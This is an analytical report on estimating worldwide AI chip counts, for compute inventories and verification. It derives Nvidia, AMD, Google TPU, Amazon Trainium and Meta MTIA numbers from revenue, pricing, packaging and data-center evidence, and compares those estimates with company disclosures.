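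Price is the weakest input. Nvidia has no public price list, and a press report of "the price of an H100" may mean the price of the bare GPU or one-eighth of the price of a complete server. Epoch cites an estimate that an eight-GPU H100 server sells for 38% more than the GPUs inside it. Nvidia sells only some of its chips in complete servers, so its average price per chip lies between the two. Epoch uses $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025.

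Epoch converts these ranges into a range for the number of chips with a Monte Carlo simulation, the same repeated random sampling it uses in its component model. It draws prices from a log-normal distribution, in which a price is as likely to be double the median as half of it. The estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval is the range that holds 90% of them. Epoch AI notes that the top of this interval is about twice the bottom for most chips in the database.

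### One quarter in numbers

Nvidia reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for August to October 2025, the third quarter of its fiscal 2026. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* splits this into $43.03 billion for compute and $8.19 billion for networking, and quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, calling sales of the H20 "insignificant". The B300, an upgraded Blackwell, brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

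In the table, hardware is assumed to make up 97% of compute revenue, and Hopper chips 5% of hardware revenue. The middle price is the geometric mean of Epoch's price range, which is the median of a log-normal distribution.

| August–October 2025 | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 610,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 355,000 |
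| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 | 80,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | | about 1.05 million |

Nvidia sold about 850,000 Blackwells in the quarter if both Blackwell prices were at the top of their ranges, and 1.1 million if both were at the bottom. If the two prices vary independently, a high price for one often offsets a low price for the other, and the 90% interval narrows to roughly 880,000 to 1.06 million. But Epoch built its B300 range by adding 10% to 20% to the B200's, so if one is wrong, the other is probably wrong in the same direction, which makes the wider range safer.

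The split of revenue between models affects the chip count most when their prices are far apart. If the B300 had brought in half of Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds, the Blackwell count would rise by only about 2%. The H20 was much cheaper, at around $12,000. A billion dollars of revenue represents about 83,000 H20s but only 23,000 B300s, so mistaking even a small amount of H20 revenue for Blackwell revenue would leave many chips out of the count.

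### The test against Nvidia's own count

Huang's figures leave out chips sold to China, so the comparison does too.

| Shipped through October 2025 | Epoch's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The errors for the two generations partly cancel in the total chip count, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it is. They cancel less in computing capacity, because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. On that measure, Epoch's estimate is about 7% too low.

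The figure of 3 million Blackwells comes from halving the 6 million dies that Huang called GPUs. The only warning on his slide was small print saying that Blackwell and Rubin, the next generation, have two GPUs per chip. By that count, Nvidia's standard 72-GPU rack holds 144. Comparing the 6 million with Epoch's 2.54 million would wrongly suggest that the revenue method misses more than half of all Blackwells. Nvidia's revenue was too low for 6 million packaged chips. At $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch's range, they would have cost $198 billion, but Nvidia's Blackwell revenue up to January 2025, plus all its compute revenue from February to October, came to only about $122 billion.

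Counts of Rubin GPUs could again be unclear about whether they mean dies or packages. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that a planned site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in its first 4.25 gigawatts. She also put Nvidia's potential revenue from Rubin systems at $40 billion per gigawatt, or about $113,000 per GPU, including processors and networking. If she was counting dies, the revenue would be about $227,000 per two-die package, which seems too high, so she was probably counting packages this time.

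Huang's figure isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's Hopper estimate, because Epoch set its price assumptions partly in light of that figure. Epoch's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. With the intended prices, the model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had shipped. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the Hopper total almost to its level before the fix.

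Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch allocates about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 5 million chips, 25% more than Nvidia's figure. Some of the extra revenue may have come from servers or the L40, though one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. Rounding could also explain part of the gap, since both of Huang's numbers look rounded.

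Blackwell is a better test, because Epoch doesn't seem to have adjusted its Blackwell prices to fit the disclosure. Epoch's 2.54 million chips contain 5.08 million dies, too far below 6 million for rounding to explain the gap. Its figures imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion, at an average of $39,400 a chip. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average would have to be about $33,400. This is possible, since the bank HSBC estimated a price of $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU for the GB200, which pairs two B200s with a processor.

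Another explanation is that Epoch credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Moving $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to 4 million but raise the Blackwell count only to about 2.77 million, so the Blackwell price is probably too high as well. In either case, the error of 15% to 25% for a single generation seems a better measure of the method's accuracy than the 2% gap in the total.

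### AMD

AMD's AI chips, sold under the name Instinct, are harder to count because AMD combines their revenue with that of its EPYC server processors. It has disclosed only a few separate figures. Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024, and MI300 series revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch estimates revenue for the other quarters from product launches and executives' comments.

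Dividing the $5 billion by chip prices gives a rough count for 2024. About 44,500 of the chips were MI300As for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. Epoch infers from the machine's cost that these sold for $6,000 to $7,500 each, or about $300 million in total. The remaining $4.7 billion would cover 310,000 to 470,000 of the main model, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000 each. AMD therefore sold roughly 360,000 to 510,000 AI chips that year, not counting small sales of an older model.

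The estimates for 2025 are less certain because Epoch had no full-year Instinct figure. In the third quarter, AMD's data center revenue was $4.34 billion, and Epoch's model assigns 40% to 53% of it to Instinct, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If AMD sold only its most expensive chip, the MI355X, at $30,000, the low end of that revenue would correspond to about 58,000 chips. If it sold only the MI350X, at $22,000, the high end would correspond to about 105,000. Sales of the older MI325X, which may have sold for as little as $10,000, would raise the upper limit.

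An error of 50,000 in AMD's count would have little effect on the world total, since it equals about 5% of the roughly one million chips Nvidia sold in about the same months. It would matter more to an inspector who has to confirm AMD's chips separately. The MI308, which AMD designed for China, adds to the difficulty because Epoch could not establish whether AMD ever shipped it in large numbers. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 after the US restricted exports of the chip.

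### Chips made but not sold

Unsold chips belong in an inventory even if the seller has written them down (reduced their value in its accounts, sometimes to zero).

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in the quarter to April 2025, and press reports that summer put its H20 stock at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. If the charge covered only those chips, it would come to around $6,900 each, which is more than Epoch's estimate of the cost of making a B200, a newer and more complex product. The charge must therefore have covered more than finished chips, and The Decoder reports that it included purchase commitments. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $12,000 costs around $3,000 to make. On that basis, 650,000 finished H20s would account for about $2 billion of the charge, and parts and orders for the rest.

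Huang told investors in May 2025 that the H20 stock "cannot be sold or repurposed", but Nvidia sold some of it outside China the next quarter (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's accounts (2026) show that it reversed $180 million of the charge that quarter, or 4%. This would be about 60,000 chips at $3,000 each, or 26,000 at $6,900. H20 sales were insignificant from August to October 2025. Nvidia reversed none of the charge from February to April 2026, and an insignificant amount in the next three months. Most of these H20s seem never to have reached a customer, and Nvidia's accounts do not show whether it scrapped them, took them apart or kept them.

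The loss to an inventory is small when measured by computing power. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so the whole reported stock equals roughly 100,000 H100s. The loss would be considerably larger if measured by memory.

The H200 stock matters more because in December 2025 the US government decided to let Nvidia sell this much more powerful chip to China. Fintool, a company that makes AI tools for investors, cited an estimate of 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory, compared with reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares shipment of 82,000 AI GPUs to China* described a plan to send up to 80,000 from existing stock by mid-February 2026.

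That plan seems to have been delayed. According to The Next Web (2026), the first H200s to reach China under the new licences shipped in the quarter ending July 26 and accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data center revenue. At $22,000 or more each, that is at most about 40,000 chips, or 6% of the reported stock. Nvidia assumed no further data center compute sales to China in its forecast for the following quarter.

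It is unclear what happened to the other 660,000. Nvidia probably sold many of them outside China, because the H200, unlike the H20, is attractive to buyers there, and Nvidia says it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its inventory figures don't show whether it did. At a 75% margin, 700,000 H200s would have cost around $4.5 billion to make. Nvidia's total inventory rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, and Kress attributed the latest increase to preparations for Rubin. Billions of dollars of H200s could have left inventory in those months without the total falling.

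Together, the two reported stocks come to about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total that Epoch published in January 2026.

### The newest totals

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for August to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its data center revenue for the nine months to October was about $272 billion, up from $131 billion in the same months of 2025.

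These figures give only a rough estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold. In August, Kress expected Rubin to make up about 20% of data center revenue in the August–October quarter. If compute was 82% of the total, and all the compute revenue that didn't come from Rubin came from B300s at last year's middle price, Nvidia sold about 1.6 million Blackwells that quarter, compared with around 970,000 a year before. This excludes Rubin chips, which have been shipping only since August and don't yet have a well-documented average price.

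Epoch now estimates cumulative sales by the designers it covers at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 10 million of them in 2025. The earlier figure of 15 million was probably lower mainly because it covered fewer months. The new total leaves out nearly all of 2026, during which Nvidia's revenue has more than doubled.

The revenue method is also getting harder to apply. Nvidia now sells general-purpose processors on their own, as AMD does. Nvidia's Grace processor brought in more than $5 billion in the year to July 2026, and its successor, Vera, is in full production. Nvidia has also started making inference systems based on a separate chip design from the startup Groq. Counting all this revenue as GPU sales would overstate the number of GPUs sold. Memory has become much more expensive, and Nvidia plans to raise prices from early 2027. After that, using last year's prices would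 inflate the count further.

Some of Nvidia's future revenue won't come from selling new chips. Under an arrangement Kress described in August, Nvidia guarantees part of a smaller cloud company's income and takes a share of what the company earns above that level. Nvidia would then receive money twice for the same chip, once when it sells the chip and again as the cloud company rents it out.

*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists $60.1 billion in revenue from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other data center customers. This split helps show who bought the chips, but not how many were sold.

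*With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) relays reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting. The focus of the investigation is unclear, and it does not establish wrongdoing. Nvidia has also helped AI startups borrow money for its chips, which makes it hard to know how much demand there would be otherwise. This matters less for a count of chips than it does to investors, because chips bought with guaranteed loans were still sold. The count would be wrong only if Nvidia had recorded revenue for chips it had not delivered, or recorded it in the wrong period.

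### What Nvidia's ledger would add

Nvidia's sales ledger should list each shipment's part number, quantity, price, date and customer. With it, an investigator could add up the chips directly instead of estimating average prices or model shares. The part numbers would distinguish B200s from B300s and H100s from H200s, and would identify the L40s that Epoch leaves out. They would also show whether "one GPU" meant a die or a package, and how many chips each board or rack contained.

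The warehouse records would be just as useful, because they should give the number of H20s and H200s in stock on any date and whether each batch was later sold, scrapped or dismantled. Warranty replacements need to be accounted for, because a company that replaces a faulty chip has shipped two, but the customer has only one that works.

An investigator could then compare Nvidia's ledger with TSMC's packaging records. If packaging firms had delivered 1,000,000 good B300s, and Nvidia's ledger showed 940,000 sold, 45,000 in stock and 5,000 scrapped, the remaining 10,000 would need an explanation. A gap that small would not be noticeable in public data, because 10,000 B300s at $43,200 each are worth $432 million, about 1% of Nvidia's compute revenue in a single quarter of 2025.

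## How can chips that Google, Amazon and Meta build for themselves be counted?

Google, Amazon and Meta design AI chips mainly for their own data centers, so their chips can't be counted by dividing sales revenue by price, as Nvidia's can. Amazon's main AI chip, Trainium, earns money only when customers rent it through AWS, the company's cloud business. In Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put chip revenue at more than $20 billion a year, and at about $50 billion if Amazon sold the year's output outright. Neither figure can be converted into a count of AI chips, because both also cover Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, a networking chip. A rented chip also brings in revenue every year, and Amazon has no list price for its chips.

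Amazon's spending isn't much more helpful. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, so a million of them would cost about $4 billion. Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was $128 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so an estimate could be off by a million chips and still seem consistent with that total.

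In-house chips cross borders on their way from Taiwan to American data centers. But Amazon doesn't sell its chips to anyone, so there is no export invoice from a chip vendor to a final customer. The customs papers may name only a server assembler and give a value that isn't a market price.

The better evidence is further up the supply chain, with TSMC, the memory makers, the server assemblers and above all the design partners that order the chips. Broadcom orders them for Google and Meta. Marvell and Alchip support Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that develops Trainium. Because outside partners handle production, Epoch AI can't use Google's or Amazon's balance sheet to estimate how many chips are still in the factory, as it does for Nvidia, and has to project the number from earlier output.

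### From Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

Google buys its finished TPUs from Broadcom, and this purchase is the closest thing to a sale that an outsider can measure. Epoch's method comes down to two formulas:

*TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share ÷ price per TPU*

*price per TPU = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)*

The gross margin is the part of the price left over after production costs.

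Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom chips make up 65% to 70% of this and networking chips the rest, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion for custom chips. The two main customers were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year, but only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

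For 2025, Epoch AI starts from about $20 billion of AI revenue, of which about $13 billion was for custom chips. It puts Google's share of the custom-chip revenue near 90%, or roughly $12 billion. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, and if its TPU spending rose at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion. This is a weak check, since Google could have shifted money between chips and buildings.

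To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing, then adds Broadcom's margin. It estimates that a TPUv7, the generation that entered production in the second half of 2025, costs between $4,600 and $5,500 to make. If the cost is $5,000 and Broadcom's margin is 58%, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.42, or about $12,000.

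| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

Suppose Google's $12 billion in 2025 went 55% to the v6e, 35% to the v5p and 10% to the v7. This split is invented but follows Epoch's description of a year in which the v6e dominated, the v5p continued at a steady rate and the v7 was just starting. Google would then have bought 1.6 million v6e, 700,000 v5p and 100,000 v7 chips, or 2.4 million in all.

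The margin matters a lot because it appears in the denominator. Across Epoch's range of 50% to 65%, the same $12 billion would cover almost 2.9 million chips at the low end and only 2 million at the high end. Tan said early in 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall, then around 75%. Broadcom's later comments pointed lower, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When a caller in early 2026 suggested 45% to 50%, Tan rejected that, and Epoch reads his answer as implying 60% to 65%. All of this is interpretation of what executives said on earnings calls. An investigator who could see what Broadcom paid to make the chips would not need the margin.

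The split between generations is even less certain, because it relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts. They told Epoch that Google tends to make one chip model at a time within each class. When the v6e, a low-cost chip suited to running models, replaced the v5e late in 2024, the two barely overlapped. Training chips such as the v5p and v7 follow one another in a separate sequence alongside these. Nvidia's generations, by contrast, overlap for several quarters.

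In January 2026 Epoch revised its model to assume these faster transitions and slightly lower margins. According to its changelog, the estimate of TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, while the estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%. So the total number of TPUs seems fairly stable under this kind of revision, but a count of any one generation could be badly off. That would be a problem for inspectors, who need to know which chips to expect in a building.

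One outside research firm estimated the prices of the older chips at $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch's medians. The same firm put the v7 at $8,000, but other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. A billion dollars buys 125,000 v7s at $8,000 each, but only about 83,000 at $12,000. This disagreement had little effect on the 2025 total because the v7 was still a small part of production, but it will have a much larger effect on 2026, when Epoch expected the v7 to be made at scale.

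Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year ended on November 2, so anyone compiling an inventory for December 31 also has to estimate the last two months of the year.

### A second partner and outside buyers

The TPU method assumes that Broadcom supplies all of Google's TPUs and that Google buys all the TPUs Broadcom supplies. The first assumption fails if Google adds a second design partner, and press reports in 2025 named the Taiwanese firm MediaTek as a likely choice. If another firm handled a fifth of Google's orders, an estimate based on Broadcom's revenue would miss that fifth, and nothing in Broadcom's accounts would show the omission. The other firm's revenue would help only if that firm reported AI chips separately.

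The second assumption has also started to fail. Epoch AI notes that Google and Broadcom decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, with deliveries likely to begin in 2026. Suppose that Broadcom sells $10 billion of TPUs to Google and $2 billion to Anthropic. An analyst who subtracts sales to every customer except Google will miss a sixth of the TPUs. One who treats the whole $12 billion as Google's will get the total about right but attribute to Google some chips that it doesn't own. If Broadcom sells Anthropic complete racks, part of the $2 billion pays for other equipment, so dividing the full amount by the price of a chip overstates the number of chips. Google could also buy TPUs and resell them, and they would then appear in both Broadcom's and Google's sales.

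Google can also place TPUs that it still owns in another company's building, or rent out TPUs in its own buildings. Neither changes the number of chips or who owns them. Epoch AI's ownership data assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. This was reasonable through 2025, and Epoch plans to revisit it as Broadcom begins selling to outside customers.

Broadcom's sales to other customers are growing too. HSBC estimated that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, down from about 90% in 2025. An analyst who uses that revenue to estimate Google's purchases therefore has to subtract more for other customers, few of which have a reason to publish what they paid.

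Errors in the TPU count affect the whole inventory. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, and that TPUs were the reason.

### How Epoch overcounted Trainium2

Epoch published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in early January 2026. Amazon (2026) announced in its quarterly results on February 5 that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch adopted Amazon's figure on March 23, according to the Epoch AI changelog. This cut its estimate by 1.1 million chips, equivalent to about 720,000 H100s, or nearly 5% of the world total it had published in January.

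The first estimate relied on evidence from data centers. Amazon has built sites for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier, and Epoch AI tracks two large campuses that it considers part of the project, at New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi. Using satellite images and statements from Amazon, it estimated that New Carlisle held 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and Madison 320,000. It then had to scale up from these two campuses to everything Amazon owned:

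*all Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2*

Epoch estimates that the campuses hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's chips, because SemiAnalysis reported that about 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity predated them. Its rough guess is that Anthropic has 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing the campuses' 1,034,000 chips by the midpoints of both ranges, 0.775 and 0.75, gives a total of about 1.8 million Trainium2 chips. The model Epoch published after the correction gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

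The total depends heavily on the two shares. If both are at the bottom of their ranges, the campuses held 42% of all Trainium2 chips, and the total is 2.5 million, the same as Epoch's first estimate. If both are at the top, the campuses held 77%, and the total is 1.35 million. Amazon's 1.4 million and Epoch's first estimate are therefore near opposite ends of the range the evidence allowed.

The campuses may also have held fewer chips than Epoch thought. In the same announcement, Amazon put Project Rainier at "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, and it often uses that name for the Indiana campus alone. Replacing Epoch's 714,000 with 500,000 and keeping the midpoints of both shares gives a total of 1.41 million, almost exactly Amazon's figure. The match could be a coincidence. Amazon had already reported nearly 500,000 chips there in October 2025, so "500,000+" may have been an outdated minimum, and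 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), written in September, still estimates about 700,000 at the site. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which input was wrong.

One clue available before January did point to a lower total. Amazon said Trainium2 revenue grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as Project Rainier came online. If Rainier accounted for all of that growth, it brought in at least 60% of Trainium2 revenue by then. Dividing the campuses' 1.03 million chips by 60% gives at most about 1.7 million rented chips. Amazon's internal use would add to this, but SemiAnalysis described Anthropic's needs as materially larger than Amazon's own.

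Amazon had also said in December 2025 that more than 1 million Trainium2 chips were in production, according to *Amazon's Trainium2 Chip Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). This minimum was consistent with either estimate.

### What packaging, buildings and announcements can each show

A forecast from almost a year earlier was much closer than Epoch's first estimate. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of CoWoS wafers to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis put 2025 production at about four times that of 2024, which implies 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of 1.375 million over the two years.

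| Evidence | Trainium2 by about the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data centers, Epoch's first estimate | 2.5 million |
| Data centers, Epoch's published model | 1.9 million (1.3–2.7 million) |
| Packaging forecast plus 2024 production | about 1.4 million |
| Amazon's announcement | more than 1.4 million |

The match between packaging and Amazon's figure is slightly worse than it looks. If a chip ships about eight weeks after it enters packaging, the chips Amazon had received by February 5 entered packaging by early December. At the rate Amazon was receiving chips in late 2025, about 25,000 a week, the forecast implies that it had received roughly 1.3 million by February 5, 7% below Amazon's figure. That is still a good result for a forecast, but it could have been partly luck, since TSMC and its customers change their allocations during the year. One success isn't enough to show how accurate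 such forecasts usually are.

An analyst who counts Trainium2 chips by building has to guess how many are in buildings nobody has found, and this guess could almost double the total. Packaging evidence avoids the problem because almost every Trainium2 passes through TSMC's packaging lines. An analyst who knows Amazon's allocation on those lines needs only the number of chips per wafer and the yield.

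Data center evidence is better than packaging records for setting a minimum and for locating chips. If two campuses hold a million Trainium2 chips, at least a million exist. Packaging records can't show that 700,000 of them are in Indiana.

A company's own announcement is the best public evidence when the wording is clear, but Amazon's wasn't entirely clear. On the earnings call, its executives said that "over 1.4 million" chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. The statement appeared outside the financial tables, so the figure could be for February 5 instead of December 31. Epoch AI treats 1.4 million as the number delivered by the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%, or 140,000 chips. An inspector would need to know the date and what "landed" means before using the number.

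Electricity use provides another test of the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw 871 watts, so 1.4 million would need about 1.2 gigawatts. It also puts Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, about half of it in Trainium2, which would mean Anthropic was using about 58% of the Trainium2 fleet. If Amazon had owned 2.5 million, the fleet would have needed 2.2 gigawatts and Anthropic's share would have been only about a third, which is hard to believe for the main customer. But the figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

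AWS's total power supply is too large to set a useful limit on the chip count. Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 alone, enough to run either number of chips with power left over for other equipment.

### Amazon's older and newer chips

Amazon's older chips add much less to its computing capacity than to its chip count. Epoch AI found two very different estimates for the first Trainium and for Inferentia, an older family designed for running models. A SemiAnalysis chart implies that TSMC packaged about 200,000 of these chips in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds that year, which would leave about a million older ones after subtracting Trainium2.

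These chips are about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would make up less than a fifth of the computing capacity of Amazon's in-house chips. Epoch reasonably treats the question as minor. But an inspector checking Amazon's holdings would expect to find either 1.6 million or 2.4 million in-house chips, depending on the estimate.

Trainium3 is the newest generation in use. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them that year. Amazon made the chip generally available in December 2025, though Jassy later wrote that it had only started shipping at the start of 2026. Epoch left Trainium3 out of its sales estimates for lack of evidence.

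Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026 say it received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months. More than half, or at least 1.05 million, were Trainium. According to Epoch's timeline, around 880,000 Trainium2 chips arrived between April and December 2025, so at least 170,000 Trainium chips must have arrived in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch's projection of 390,000 for that quarter is also consistent with Amazon's figures, and would bring Trainium's share of the 2.1 million to about 60%. These figures don't show how many of the chips were Trainium3.

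The highlights of Amazon's next results, in July, did not include a Trainium count. Amazon (2026) reported that its chip business, again including Graviton, had passed $25 billion a year in revenue. In October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out to about 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million it reported in the spring. But the October figure also includes Nvidia's chips, so it is only an upper limit for Trainium. If Trainium still makes up more than half, Amazon is installing at least 1.1 million Trainium chips a year.

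Companies increasingly announce chip deals in gigawatts, which are even harder to convert into chip counts. OpenAI has committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027, and Anthropic will get up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium generations. At 871 watts each, 2 gigawatts would power 2.3 million Trainium2 chips, but only half as many chips of a later generation that draws twice as much power.

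New chip generations also make it harder to count chips from outside a building. Amazon has configured its data centers so that it can replace Trainium2 chips with Trainium3 without other major changes, as Semafor's *Amazon's AI chip upgrades fuel broader fears about depreciation* (2025) reported. A satellite image wouldn't reveal the swap, so an analyst could keep listing 700,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana after Amazon had moved or scrapped them.

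Sales of Trainium will eventually produce invoices, but only for the chips that Amazon sells. Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links the decision to TSMC's capacity. If Amazon reports sales and rentals as one total, the revenue will be as hard to interpret as it is now.

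### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. According to Epoch AI, most are probably the older MTIA 100 and 200, because Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300. Each of the older chips has a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Hypothetically, 500,000 chips with a tenth of an H100's power each would add only 50,000 H100-equivalents to the world total.

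Meta's payments to Broadcom don't narrow the number of MTIA chips much. The $987 million from 2024 may include other products, and there is no well-supported price for the chip. The money would buy almost 500,000 chips at $2,000 each, or fewer than 200,000 at $5,000.

The checks that work best for other AI chips would also miss the older MTIA chips. According to Meta's published specifications, the first two generations use ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM. An investigator who relied on HBM deliveries would find none of them and would have to look for their logic dies in TSMC's records. A treaty on large-scale training could probably exclude such weak chips by setting a minimum performance, but a registry of every data center AI chip would have to include them.

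Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips, but Epoch found too little public information to estimate how many. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom. Broadcom would record OpenAI's payments under the same heading as Google's and Meta's, which is another reason Google's share will be harder to estimate from now on.

Epoch thinks the chip families it doesn't track, including MTIA, Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the products of several startups, together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The families it does track total about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the rest would come to less than about 2.2 million. Epoch bases this limit partly on memory and packaging data and partly on the argument that people would have heard about a larger program. That argument is fairly good for companies that sell chips, since they need customers,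 but weaker for companies that build chips for their own use.

Company targets are a poor substitute for counts. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, worth about $3 billion, but wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year. A count based on the target would probably have included many chips that Intel never made or sold.

### Who could provide an exact count

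Broadcom's shipping records would probably improve the count of in-house chips the most. They should list the part number, quantity and customer for every TPU and MTIA chip it has supplied. With them, an investigator would not need to estimate the custom-chip share, Google's share, the margin or the split between generations. The records would also separate TPUs shipped to Google from those shipped to Anthropic, and replace Meta's "hundreds of thousands" with a number for each generation.

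No single outside partner can provide a full count of Amazon's Trainium chips. Marvell and Alchip would have records only of the chips they worked on, so an investigator would need to know which firm handled which generation and whether Amazon ordered any production itself. Annapurna Labs should have the full list, but it is part of Amazon, not an outside partner.

The main difference between these chips and Nvidia's is that no outside buyer keeps a second record of them. When Nvidia sells a GPU to Microsoft, both companies record it, and both have a reason to get the number right because one is charging for it and the other is paying. Amazon designs, receives and owns its Trainium chips. If it left 50,000 of them off its asset register, an investigator would have to find the gap by comparing the register with records from companies Amazon doesn't control, mainly TSMC, the memory makers and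 the server assemblers.

TSMC's records cover every company in this section except where another foundry or packaging firm did the work. Because Broadcom places orders for several companies, an investigator would first need a list matching each Broadcom part number to Google, Meta or another customer. Broadcom could supply the list, and a laboratory could confirm it by opening chips such as TPUs and measuring their dies.

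The assemblers' records would then show how many chips went onto boards and into racks, and where the racks went. This step identifies chips that passed their tests at TSMC but broke during assembly, and spares that never went into a server.

The comparison also has to allow for chips still in production. If Amazon receives 30,000 Trainium chips a week (390,000 a quarter) and each takes eight weeks from the start of packaging to shipment, TSMC's total will exceed Amazon's by about 240,000 even if every chip is accounted for.

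## How much of China's own AI chip output can be seen?

An investigator can check the counts of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips against the records of TSMC and three memory makers, but China is building a supply chain that doesn't need those companies. Huawei designs the Ascend, the country's leading AI chip, and Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, designs the Siyuan. The foundry SMIC makes the logic dies. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience in packaging, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce HBM.

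Foreign companies still supply many of the inputs, including chipmaking machines and chemicals, and until recently they also supplied logic dies and HBM. Their records can show how much entered China but not how many finished chips were made there, because the chips rarely leave China. Cambricon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists sales of 67,000 yuan (about $10,000) outside mainland China, out of 6.5 billion yuan in total.

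### Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei doesn't publish a count of Ascends, and outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 812,000. The most detailed is SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which in September 2025 forecast 805,000, mostly the 910C, which contains two logic dies where the older 910B has one. The brokerage Bernstein and the bank Mizuho both expected 700,000, though Mizuho's figure also includes the still older 910A, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). IDC counted about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

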